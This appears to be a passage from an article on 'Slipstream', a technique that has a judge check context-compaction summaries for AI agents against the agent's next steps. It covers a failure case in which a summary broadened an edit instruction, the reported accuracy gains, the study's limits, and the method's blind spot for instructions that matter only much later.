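The agent's next steps show what it needed, which neither the summarizer nor an ordinary accuracy check could identify in advance. In one failure where those steps weren't checked, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file untouched. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. If the agent had continued from the full history, it would have gone straight to testing, which would have exposed the mistake.

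Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points in coding and web research. In the coding test, running the summarizer in the background without the judge saved time but did not improve accuracy, so the coding gain came from the judge's check. The judge rejected fewer than one summary in ten. The researchers tested only two fairly small open models, and in the coding tasks they compacted the context after 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the limits of current models.

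The check works best for information the agent needs soon. In the coding tests, 88% of the errors that changed an agent's behavior did so within three steps, but an instruction such as "do not release this before Friday" may not matter for hundreds of steps. The judge would see no sign that the agent needed the instruction and could approve a summary that omits it. The check also does not restore anything lost in an earlier compaction, because by then the "full" history the agent works from already begins with a summary.
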